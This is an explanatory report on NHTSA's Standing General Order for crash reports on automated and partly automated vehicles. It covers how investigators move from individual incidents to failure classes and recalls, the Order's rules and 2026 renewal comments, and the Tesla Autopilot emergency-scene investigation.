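# Finding recurring failures of AI systems in mandatory incident reports: the US Standing General Order on automated-vehicle crashes and its lessons for AI incident reporting

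## Incidents, failure classes and safety defects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Since 2021, its Standing General Order (the Order) has required named companies to report certain crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles. Before then, the agency had few sources of prompt crash notices, and these varied by manufacturer, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The Order is meant to give NHTSA early notice of crashes that may point to safety defects. The European Union and California have since passed laws requiring developers of some other AI systems to report serious failures, so the Order is now a precedent outside the car industry.

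Each report covers one crash. A regulator also needs to know whether the same fault will cause more crashes, but can seldom tell from the reports alone because they are brief and often incomplete.

### Levels of driving automation

Engineers describe driving automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 0 car has no driving automation, and a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, which millions of cars now have, handles both at once, but the human remains the driver and must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on, though a Level 3 system may need a human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no human within set conditions, such as a particular city or kind of road, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS).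 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates at Level 4.

### A car hits a chain

At 3:12 one morning in May 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel turned left into a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona, and hit a hanging chain at 4 miles per hour. The collision damaged the car and the chain, and Waymo reported no injuries. *Report 30270-10891*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes an *incident*, meaning one event at one place and time.

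A *failure class* is a set of incidents that share a mechanism in the system. NHTSA has a near equivalent, the "common fault condition", which its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) defines as the same or a similar part, failure mode and conditions leading to failure. Incidents with similar symptoms can have different mechanisms. For example, NHTSA is running two investigations of Honda engines that fail to restart after switching themselves off at a stop. The failures look alike to the driver but appear to have different root causes, and they respond differently to repairs.

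Crash reports are hard to sort into failure classes because they mostly describe what the car hit, while the class depends on why the car hit it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) grouped chains, gates and "other gate-like roadway barriers" together, and attributed the collisions either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded, which are arguably two classes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a slide deck in which NHTSA staff sorted 1,493 ADS crashes by type, puts chains, cables and ropes in one category and automatic gate arms in another. Either grouping is a reasonable first guess, but to identify the mechanism, an investigator needs sensor logs and software records that the reports do not contain.

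A *safety defect* is a legal category with two parts, the first of which is the defect itself. NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin that courts find a defect when a vehicle or its equipment suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes foreseeable misuse. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rates of comparable components, the component's importance to safety and the severity of the harm. The performance record is enough to establish a defect, even if the cause of the failures is unknown. If engineers know the root cause of a hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet, and NHTSA applies that rule to software.

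The second part is an unreasonable risk to safety. The defect must be likely to cause or contribute to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. For a grave hazard such as an engine fire, an "exceedingly small" number is enough.

An investigator can therefore establish a defect by counting failures or by explaining one, and incident reports mainly help with counting. In the Waymo recall, NHTSA had cited seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo supplied nine more. None caused an injury, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. It still recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles, all of which already had the replacement. The Tempe collision happened more than four months after Waymo had finished updating the fleet. The company had promised only that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting such barriers, and a recall can satisfy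 the law even if the same class of failure continues at a lower rate.

### From screening to recall

In 2019, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation received 75,267 consumer complaints and more than 125,000 field reports and service bulletins from manufacturers, and it opened 37 new investigations. The process begins with *screening*, in which staff discard submissions unrelated to vehicle safety, read the rest for patterns and run statistical checks for outliers. When several reports appear to share a fault, an investigator places the problem on a risk matrix by severity and frequency (as a normalized rate). In NHTSA's published generic matrix, a hazard that could kill and gives the driver little or no warning is rated red from the second of five frequency levels, while one that causes only minor injuries is rated yellow at most.

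Judged by injuries alone, the chain collisions would sit in that bottom row, but NHTSA still opened a case. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency uses the matrices to aid deliberation, has separate ones for particular hazards, and sets no minimum number of complaints. It opened one investigation in November 2026 based on five reports of a breaking chest clip on a child seat, and another in January 2026 based on a single crash, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

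The first formal stage is the *preliminary evaluation*, which requires credible evidence of a possible safety defect. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the opening document of the Waymo case, lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Some came from reports under the Order and others from public sources. They included collisions with chains, gates and parked cars as well as apparent traffic violations, and one stated aim of the evaluation was to assess "any commonalities". NHTSA thus suspected a failure class before it could define one. Its main tool at this stage is a letter requesting technical documents and records of similar events from the manufacturer. By the time it wrote to Waymo, NHTSA had found nine more reports of similar incidents.

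If the replies suggest a defect but do not establish its scope, cause or severity, the case moves to an *engineering analysis*. Investigators can then test vehicles, commission crash inspections and ask other manufacturers for data on comparable products. One of the Honda investigations, based on 701 complaints, is at this stage.

A *recall* requires sufficient evidence of a safety-related defect. NHTSA can convene a panel of experts, send a letter requesting a recall and finally order one. The statute's section on *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires the Secretary of Transportation to notify the manufacturer immediately after initially deciding that a defect exists. Few cases reach that decision. Manufacturers must file a recall report within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, and they ordinarily do so while the investigation is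 still running.

NHTSA closed the Waymo case after 14 months without moving to an engineering analysis, citing two recalls and its own data analysis (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). The agency now aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months and an engineering analysis in 18, up from earlier targets of 120 days and one year. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) audited a sample of 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed the earlier targets, according to Motor1. Software changes faster than these investigations proceed, and Waymo had replaced the version in question across its fleet less than eight months into the investigation.

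NHTSA has two further procedures for problems with recalls and reports. It opens a *recall query* when failures continue after the repair, or when the recall seems to have covered too few vehicles. It opened one on Waymo in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses happened after the date of the software fix. It opens an *audit query* when reports are late or missing, to check whether a company has met its reporting duties. Because NHTSA relies on companies to describe their own failures, audit queries are its main check on the data. Stout's *Q & A about Q's* recounts that in 2014 NHTSA opened an audit query into Honda's failure to submit complete early-warning data, the regular reports on deaths, injuries and complaints that manufacturers must send the agency.

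### From event to report

A failure becomes a useful report only if it passes a series of hurdles. The event must occur, the company must notice it, it must meet the reporting threshold, the company must file, and the report must describe the event correctly. For each mile driven, the chance of a usable report is a product:

*r = e × n × t × f × d*

Here *e* is the probability of the event in that mile, *n* the probability that the company notices it, *t* that the event meets the threshold, *f* that the company files a report, and *d* that the description is good enough for a reader to recognize the failure. Each probability after *e* is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

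A hypothetical fleet that hits a thin barrier once every 100,000 miles would have 100 such collisions in 10 million miles. In this example, the company notices 90% of the collisions, and 20% of those meet the reporting threshold. It reports 95% of these, and 60% of the reports make clear what the car hit. The regulator therefore gets about 10 usable reports (100 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6). If the company noticed only 30% of the collisions, the regulator would get about three, even though the software and roads were the same.

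The share of events that goes unreported differs between companies, which biases the counts and means a regulator cannot correct them simply by scaling up. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems (ADS) tend to record and transmit a lot of data, while many Level 2 cars transmit little and belong to private owners. Their makers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. The reporting threshold also makes severe events more likely to be reported, especially since June 2025, when a property-damage minimum took effect for minor ADS crashes.

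Reports may also describe a crash poorly. Companies must file whether or not they have verified the information, and they have no duty to find out more. In the Tempe report, the coded field for the object reads "Other Fixed Object", and the word "chain" appears only in the free-text narrative. A company can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative from the public version, and without it an outside researcher could not tell this collision from one with a pole.

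Regulators can also use a system's mileage to infer from one known incident that others have probably happened. In 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after a single incident in which a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and had passed 100 million in total, so NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened without its knowledge.

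### Counts, rates and comparisons

That inference needed a mileage figure, and the Order does not collect one. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. Suppose one fleet reports 50 crashes in 25 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first has five times as many crashes on file. Its rate, though, is 2 per million miles against 10 for the second, so the fleet with the shorter list crashes five times as often. (Drug regulators, who also lack good figures on use, partly get around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares shares of reports instead of rates.)

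Finding a failure class does not require an incident rate. A few well-described incidents with a plausible common mechanism are enough to start investigating, even if many others went unreported. Ranking two systems by safety requires much stronger data. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is valid only if the outcomes, exposure, driving conditions and the way events reach the record all match. In their view, incident counts can be valuable for detecting failures even when they are unfit for ranking systems.

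To compare automated vehicles with human drivers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from 1,692 records filed under the Order for Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, which left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then removed events off public roads, events with a human driving and events too trivial to count as crashes, leaving 736. Because human drivers don't report over half of their crashes to police, the researchers also read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported that crash. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

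Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for the last step. Its driverless cars had an estimated 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Both figures exclude freeways. The estimate depends on subjective readings of partly redacted text, but studies using other methods have reached similar results.

The same filters remove most of the evidence needed to investigate collisions with chains and gates. All 16 collisions in Waymo's recall report fall within the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but only one of the 64 Waymo crashes used to calculate their headline rate was a collision with a fixed object.

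## The Standing General Order: who must report which crashes

NHTSA issued the Order under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the main US vehicle safety law, which lets the agency demand reports or answers from any person "by general or special order" (49 U.S.C. 30166(g)). This meant NHTSA didn't have to write a new regulation, which would normally have required a published proposal and public comment. *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) bound each company as soon as NHTSA served that company. Each company had to report crashes it learned about from the tenth day after it was served.

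The agency reasoned that driving automation, including its software, counts as "motor vehicle equipment", so its makers have the usual duty to recall defective products. It also cited a 1977 appeals court ruling that the Act exists to prevent injuries, so a regulator need not wait for people to get hurt before acting. The agency expected defects in sensors, software decisions and over-the-air updates, and, for Level 2 cars, in the way drivers come to rely too much on the system.

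NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains why the early-warning reports that manufacturers already sent the agency were poorly suited to monitoring automated-vehicle crashes. Manufacturers file them quarterly, too late for NHTSA to send investigators to a recent crash. They have to report a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, and low-volume manufacturers do not have to report injuries. The reports do not identify which cars have automated systems, and companies that only operate driverless cars, and do not manufacture them, do not file these reports.

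### How the rules changed

The first Order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) followed within weeks and only replaced a PDF form with a web form. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies more time to report crashes whose worst outcome was a tow-away or an air bag deployment. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, abolished one-day reports and ended the reporting requirement for some crashes.

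| Most serious outcome of the crash | 2021 version | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or transport to a hospital | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved | 1 day if involved | 5 days if struck |
| Air bag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, ADS car | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away, Level 2 car | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
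| Anything less, ADS car | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, subject to a damage test |
| Anything less, Level 2 car | No report | No report | No report |

A *vulnerable road user* is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so the term includes motorcyclists. Until 2025, a vulnerable road user counted as involved in a crash if they had allegedly influenced the driving of any vehicle in it. If a driverless car braked for a cyclist and a van ran into the back of it, the company had one day to report the crash. The cyclist now triggers a report, due within five days, only if one of the vehicles hits them.

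### The current rules

The Order binds only the 106 companies now on its service list, which include carmakers, developers of driving software, shuttle operators, parts suppliers and chip firms such as Nvidia. Private owners, independent dealers and government bodies do not have to report crashes, and a new company does not have to until NHTSA adds it to the list.

A *crash* is any impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's collision. A crash is reportable only if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

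The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system gives up control, or the driver takes it, shortly before impact. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels a little over half a mile in that time. Since 2023, "engaged" has also included failed attempts to switch the system on, which helps catch crashes where the driver wrongly believed the car was steering.

All deadlines run from the moment a company has *notice* of a crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source in any form, including allegations, and gives vehicle data, customer complaints, news reports and lawsuits as examples. The only exception is a crash the company knows about solely from another company's report under the Order, if it has nothing materially different to add.

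A company then has five calendar days, including weekends, to report a crash that meets any of these conditions:

- someone died, or went to a hospital for treatment;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved one of the company's ADS cars.

The injury, air bag deployment or tow-away can involve any vehicle in the crash. The company must report other ADS crashes monthly if it can reasonably expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its car was the only vehicle involved, or if its car struck another vehicle or an object. The monthly report is due on the 15th of the month after the company received notice of the crash.

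Companies must fill in what they know and explain any gaps. For five-day reports, they must also file an update by the 15th of the following month if they receive materially new information about any of nine fields. These include the severity of injuries, whether the system was engaged, and the narrative, but not the coded field for the object the car hit, so companies have to correct that information through the narrative. Until 2025, the duty to update covered any material fact and also applied to monthly reports.

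NHTSA publishes the reports, and companies can ask it to withhold only three fields: the name of the automation version, the narrative, and whether the car was within its *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. In the narrative, a company must bracket the words it considers confidential, and it must send NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. If the request is properly filed, NHTSA withholds those words until its chief counsel rules, even if the claim is weak. NHTSA also removes personal information, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

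NHTSA's staff see the full reports, so redactions mostly hurt outsiders, who lose the narrative. If the software version is also missing, they may be unable to tell whether a failure continued after an update.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily rate, fines would reach the cap in more than 13 years for one missing report and in about 50 days for 100. NHTSA can also refer a company to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

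The current version lasts for three years from April 24, 2025.

### Three invented crashes

Suppose a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) is waiting at a red light when another car bumps it from behind. Nobody needs a hospital, both cars drive away, and the operator expects $600 in damage. This counts as a crash, and the automated driving system was engaged. But the company does not have to report it, because it meets none of the conditions for a five-day report, the damage is below $1,000, a second vehicle was involved, and the robotaxi did not strike anything. Before June 2025, the company would have had to include the crash in a monthly report.

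NHTSA meant this exemption to filter out crashes in which another vehicle runs into a stationary ADS car. The wording covers more crashes than that, since it depends only on which vehicle struck the other. If the robotaxi had braked hard for no reason and the car behind had hit it, the company would still not have to report the crash, even though its software had contributed to it. In practice the exemption may cover fewer crashes than it seems to, because sensors are expensive. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that a small fender bender on an ADS car could easily cost more than $1,000.

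Next, suppose the robotaxi drives into a chain across an alley, again causing $600 of damage. The company would have to file a monthly report because the robotaxi struck an object and was the only vehicle involved, and either fact alone is enough. The report would be due even if the damage came to only $50, but not if the chain and the car were both undamaged, because the collision would then not count as a crash. If the company learned of the collision on May 1, it would have until June 15 to report it. NHTSA should therefore still hear about low-speed collisions like those behind Waymo's 2025 recall, but possibly six weeks after the company does.

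Finally, a driver using a Level 2 system on a highway drifts into a barrier. The air bags do not deploy, paramedics treat the driver at the roadside, and a tow truck takes the car away. The carmaker had one day to report such a crash under the first Order and five days under the 2023 version. Now it does not have to report the crash, because a tow-away no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable and the monthly reporting requirement never covered Level 2 cars.

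The same crash in a robotaxi would still require a report within five days. NHTSA justifies the difference on the grounds that an ADS does all of the driving and so warrants closer oversight. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but if a fault in a Level 2 system tended to wreck cars without setting off air bags or sending anyone to a hospital, NHTSA would now receive very little evidence of it under the Order.

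### What reporting costs, and why NHTSA cut it back

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will file 9,574 reports a year under the current rules. About 3,700 of these would be first reports of Level 2 crashes and 5,400 first reports of ADS crashes, with updates making up the rest. NHTSA allows two hours for each report, one for an engineer and one divided among two managers and a lawyer. The estimated total is 19,208 hours a year, compared with 31,319 under the previous approval, at a cost to the companies of about $2.4 million.

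Reading the reports takes NHTSA much less time. NHTSA expects three-quarters of them to need 15 minutes each and the rest to need two hours, for a total of 6,582 hours a year. That is roughly the work of three full-time analysts. (The same document gives the reduction in the companies' burden as 30,220.5 hours, which does not match the difference of 12,111 between its own totals.)

The carmakers think NHTSA's estimate is far too low because it counts only the reports that companies file. To identify reportable crashes, a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about, and staff must repeatedly revisit some because the first accounts are ambiguous. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation cited an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022, though not all of them involved cars with driver assistance. NHTSA stood by its figure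 and replied that many reports are straightforward, which may be true but doesn't account for the time companies spend on crashes that turn out not to be reportable.

NHTSA's biggest change to the urgent reports was to drop the one-day deadline. Companies had complained that it forced them to keep staff available every day of the year, and some commenters said the haste made mistakes more likely. NHTSA said it often did not follow up on the reports for several days anyway. Most companies also contacted the agency directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA concluded that the one-day reports were not worth the trouble, but kept a five-day deadline because evidence can disappear if investigators wait longer.

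The point about direct contact is the weakest of these reasons, because most companies make that contact voluntarily and each decides which crashes are noteworthy. A regulator most needs a firm deadline for the crashes that a company would rather not discuss, and the company may now wait five days to report those.

NHTSA had a stronger case for reducing duplicate reports. Previously, the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator could each file a report on the same crash. The agency found that the extra reports added little and sometimes confused its staff, who could not always tell at once that they already knew about the crash. Now one company can report on behalf of the others, unless another has materially different information. Each company is still responsible for making sure that someone has filed. With fewer duplicates, NHTSA has less chance of catching an omission by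 comparing two accounts of the same crash.

It also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This saves small companies a lot of pointless paperwork, but makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no reportable crashes or failed to report them.

### The 2026 consultation

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it collects information from the public. In March 2023, OMB had last approved the Order's reporting requirements, for three years. NHTSA requested comments on a renewal in a March 4 notice in the Federal Register (2026). It received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported renewal but proposed changes, some of which conflicted with each other.

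**Mileage and near misses.** In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026), who runs Robo Shepherd, asked NHTSA to collect the miles driven with each system engaged and publish rates as miles per event, sorted by the kinds of road and weather a system can handle. Marsh also wanted companies to report near misses and crashes that the automation had avoided. NHTSA replied that the Order is an early-warning system and is not designed for comparing companies. It said that collecting mileage or near misses would change the Order's focus and add to the reporting burden, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation.

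The objection is persuasive for near misses, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one, and there could be a great many. It is less persuasive for mileage. Many Level 2 carmakers might struggle to supply mileage because some of their cars send back little data, but robotaxi operators track their fleets closely, and Waymo already publishes its totals. Mileage is also useful before an investigation begins, as it was when NHTSA opened the school-bus case against Waymo.

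**Minor crashes.** *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026), written on behalf of the state officials who register vehicles and license drivers, criticized the exemption for crashes that cause little damage and in which another vehicle strikes the ADS car. The ADS may have failed to notice the approaching vehicle or to get out of its way. One such crash may be trivial, but a pattern of them could be an early sign of a defect. The association slightly overstated the exemption, since it thought a crash was reportable only if it met both the $1,000 test and the test of which vehicle did the striking, when meeting either one is enough.

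NHTSA accepted that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still, but after reviewing thousands of reports since 2021, it believed that minor crashes were less likely than others to produce useful information. It would still learn of the serious cases through five-day reports, and of some others through consumer complaints and the press. The agency gave no figures on how often minor crashes had contributed to an investigation, so outsiders cannot check its judgment.

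The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA for a wider exemption that would remove minor property damage from the definition of a crash and exclude all ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. That would have eliminated most reports of low-speed collisions with chains and gates, which so far have been much more useful than the small amount of damage would suggest. NHTSA kept the definition because it is broad and objective and leaves companies few judgment calls about what to report.

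**Notice.** Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, argued that the definition of notice lets carmakers avoid learning about crashes. It cited Ford, which collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, but had not set up the program to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal crash investigators contacted it after a month. Consumer Reports wanted any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes.

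The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, by contrast, complained that the definition was so broad that companies had to keep reviewing masses of irrelevant claims, although it did not include a narrower definition in its requested changes. NHTSA kept the wording and noted that it covers information from any source, not only data sent by the car. This does not address Consumer Reports' objection that companies can choose not to collect the information. Requiring companies to seek out this information would probably do more than any other proposal to make reports from different carmakers comparable, but it would be expensive for those whose cars transmit little data.

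Carmakers wanted NHTSA to stop collecting crash reports on Level 2 systems, which combine steering assistance with adaptive cruise control. They argued that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA has other sources of information in early-warning reports and consumer complaints. They added that Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so the reporting burden would keep growing. But early-warning reports do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, which was one of NHTSA's reasons for issuing the Order. NHTSA replied that the Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations.

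If the reports had to continue, the carmakers wanted to shorten the window from 30 seconds to five, to match an international regulation on driver assistance. They also wanted five business days to file instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused both requests. It said that 30 seconds allows for the time a driver needs to take over and for confusion about who is driving, and that a shorter window would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The first reason is better than the second, because the 2025 amendment had already made new reports of minor ADS crashes and Level 2 tow-aways not comparable with old ones.

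**Redactions and verification.** Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, count as confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law bars it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had withheld. It also rejected proposals to have reports independently verified, because verification would delay them and the agency accepts unverified allegations so that it can act while the evidence is fresh.

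NHTSA made no changes. It considered the existing balance about right and said most of the proposals would alter the Order's scope and nature, which it did not intend to do in a renewal. On May 26 it published its replies and invited another 30 days of comments, this time addressed to OMB.

It is unclear whether OMB has since approved the renewal, and the previous approval may have lapsed in the meantime. In March NHTSA asked for an "extension" of a "currently approved" collection, but its May notice requested a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, though the supporting documents still used the earlier wording. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring an information request that lacks a valid OMB number, so a company fined for missing a report during a lapse could have a defense, even though the Order itself runs until April 2028.

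NHTSA also plans to turn the Order into a regulation. The carmakers had asked for this, arguing that a system covering most new cars should not rest on an order that the agency can impose by itself. NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window as part of that work. A published proposal would let the other commenters raise their requests again.

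## Tesla Autopilot and other driver-assistance systems that hit stopped vehicles

Level 2 crash reports informed several investigations, including one into Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. On August 13, 2021, about six weeks after issuing the Order, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE21-020) of Autopilot because Teslas kept running into vehicles at emergency scenes.

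### Eleven crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla hit at least one vehicle at a scene where emergency crews were attending an earlier incident. One person died and 17 were injured. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every case, NHTSA had confirmed that the car was using Autopilot or only its cruise control as it approached.

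Ten of the eleven crashes happened before the Order existed, so it played little part in finding this pattern. In the earliest, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had already found that the driver in that crash relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*.

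NHTSA had defined the suspected type of failure by what the cars hit. It planned to examine both how well Autopilot detected obstacles and how it kept drivers attentive, so the investigation could have found a problem with either.

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then the case covered 16 crashes at emergency or road-maintenance scenes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). NHTSA had dropped one of the original eleven because the Tesla hit a vehicle parked out of traffic with no lights on, and it had added six. Tesla had disclosed two of the six in reply to a letter NHTSA sent before the Order existed. Three happened after the investigation opened, and NHTSA did not explain how it learned of them. The sixth, a 2020 collision with a police vehicle, is the only one of the 16 that NHTSA explicitly traced to the Order. The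 report came in March 2022, more than a year after the crash. (NHTSA's text puts this crash in El Paso, but its list has one in Houston instead.)

In most of the 16 crashes, the car's collision warning activated just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. A rule covering only crashes with the system on at impact would therefore have missed many of them, which is a good argument for the Order's 30-second window.

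In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, long enough for a car to travel about 760 feet at 65 miles per hour. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had further data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all eleven cars had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of those cars gave no alert about the driver's attention before the last minute, and four of the nine gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on.

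The drivers were apparently complying with Tesla's driver monitoring but not reacting to a visible hazard. This suggested a problem with the monitoring, which could still be a defect under NHTSA's rule on foreseeable misuse.

The agency also looked beyond emergency scenes, at 191 crashes that had enough data for a close review and seemed typical of wider patterns. It removed 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because there was too little evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be driving in conditions the owner's manual warned about, such as on an icy road. Investigators picked the 191 partly because they seemed typical, so these shares are not estimates for all Autopilot crashes.

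### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes, reported up to August 30, 2023, in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It kept 467 and set aside 489. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks them down as follows.

| Classification | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
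|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept:** front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| **Kept:** car lost traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| **Kept:** driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| **Set aside:** another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| **Set aside:** unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
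| **Set aside:** test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| **Set aside:** other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

For the earlier batch, investigators studied onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's movements around the time of a crash. For the later batch, which came entirely through the Order, they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and obtained video and logs for only some of the crashes. For the others, they based their level of confidence on what material Tesla said it held.

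That gave Tesla some influence over the results, since its narratives could make another driver look responsible. The totals show little sign of this. NHTSA blamed another vehicle in 19% of the earlier crashes and 16% of the later ones. It also had to discard 15% of the earlier crashes and 13% of the later ones for lack of data. NHTSA could evidently classify most of the reports with the full narratives, which outside researchers often cannot see.

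Frontal collisions fell from 32% of crashes in the earlier batch to 13% in the later one. This may be because NHTSA had mostly heard about crashes that were dramatic or that it had asked about, while the Order required reports of all crashes above a fixed threshold. If so, the Order was more useful for finding the other two groups of crashes than the one that started the case.

It is impossible to tell exactly how many of the 467 crashes came through the Order, because NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) counts 421 that appeared in Order reports or the media without separating the two. Tesla supplied 259 directly, 12 appeared in consumer complaints and 10 in early-warning data, and many crashes appeared in more than one source. The later batch alone contributed 216 of the crashes that NHTSA kept, so the Order supplied between 46% and 90% of the total. Four of the 13 fatal crashes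 appeared in neither the Order's files nor the media, though some may have happened before the Order existed.

### Why the finding concerned drivers

To judge whether a driver could have avoided a frontal collision, investigators measured how long the hazard would have been in view. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 in the earlier batch:

- 10 seconds or more in 19 crashes;
- 5 to 10 seconds in 40;
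- 2 to 5 seconds in 42;
- less than 2 seconds in 8.

They then used data from 135 crashes to check what the driver did. In 82%, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered less than one second before impact.

In its summary, NHTSA says an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or lessen the severity of all 211 frontal collisions, but the measurements cover only about half of them. For hazards visible for less than two seconds, NHTSA argued only that a prompt reaction could have made the crash less severe.

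Autopilot had failed to deal with these obstacles, but that alone was weak grounds for finding a defect, because the driver of a Level 2 system is supposed to handle whatever the system misses. NHTSA instead examined whether Tesla's controls kept drivers ready to do that. The drivers had met the requirements of Tesla's driver monitoring and still crashed, and the pattern appeared across all models and hardware versions.

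This explanation also covered crashes unrelated to obstacles. In the accidental-override group, a driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on and kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes in the earlier batch, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. In the low-traction group, cars slid off wet or slippery roads where Tesla advised against using Autopilot. Better detection of parked fire trucks would have prevented none of these crashes, but a system that kept drivers attentive and restricted where they could use it might have prevented some of each kind.

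NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems, sending information requests to twelve companies and testing some of their cars. In the other cars it tested, lane centering paused when the driver nudged the wheel, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from steering. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak driver monitoring with a system that did so much of the driving.

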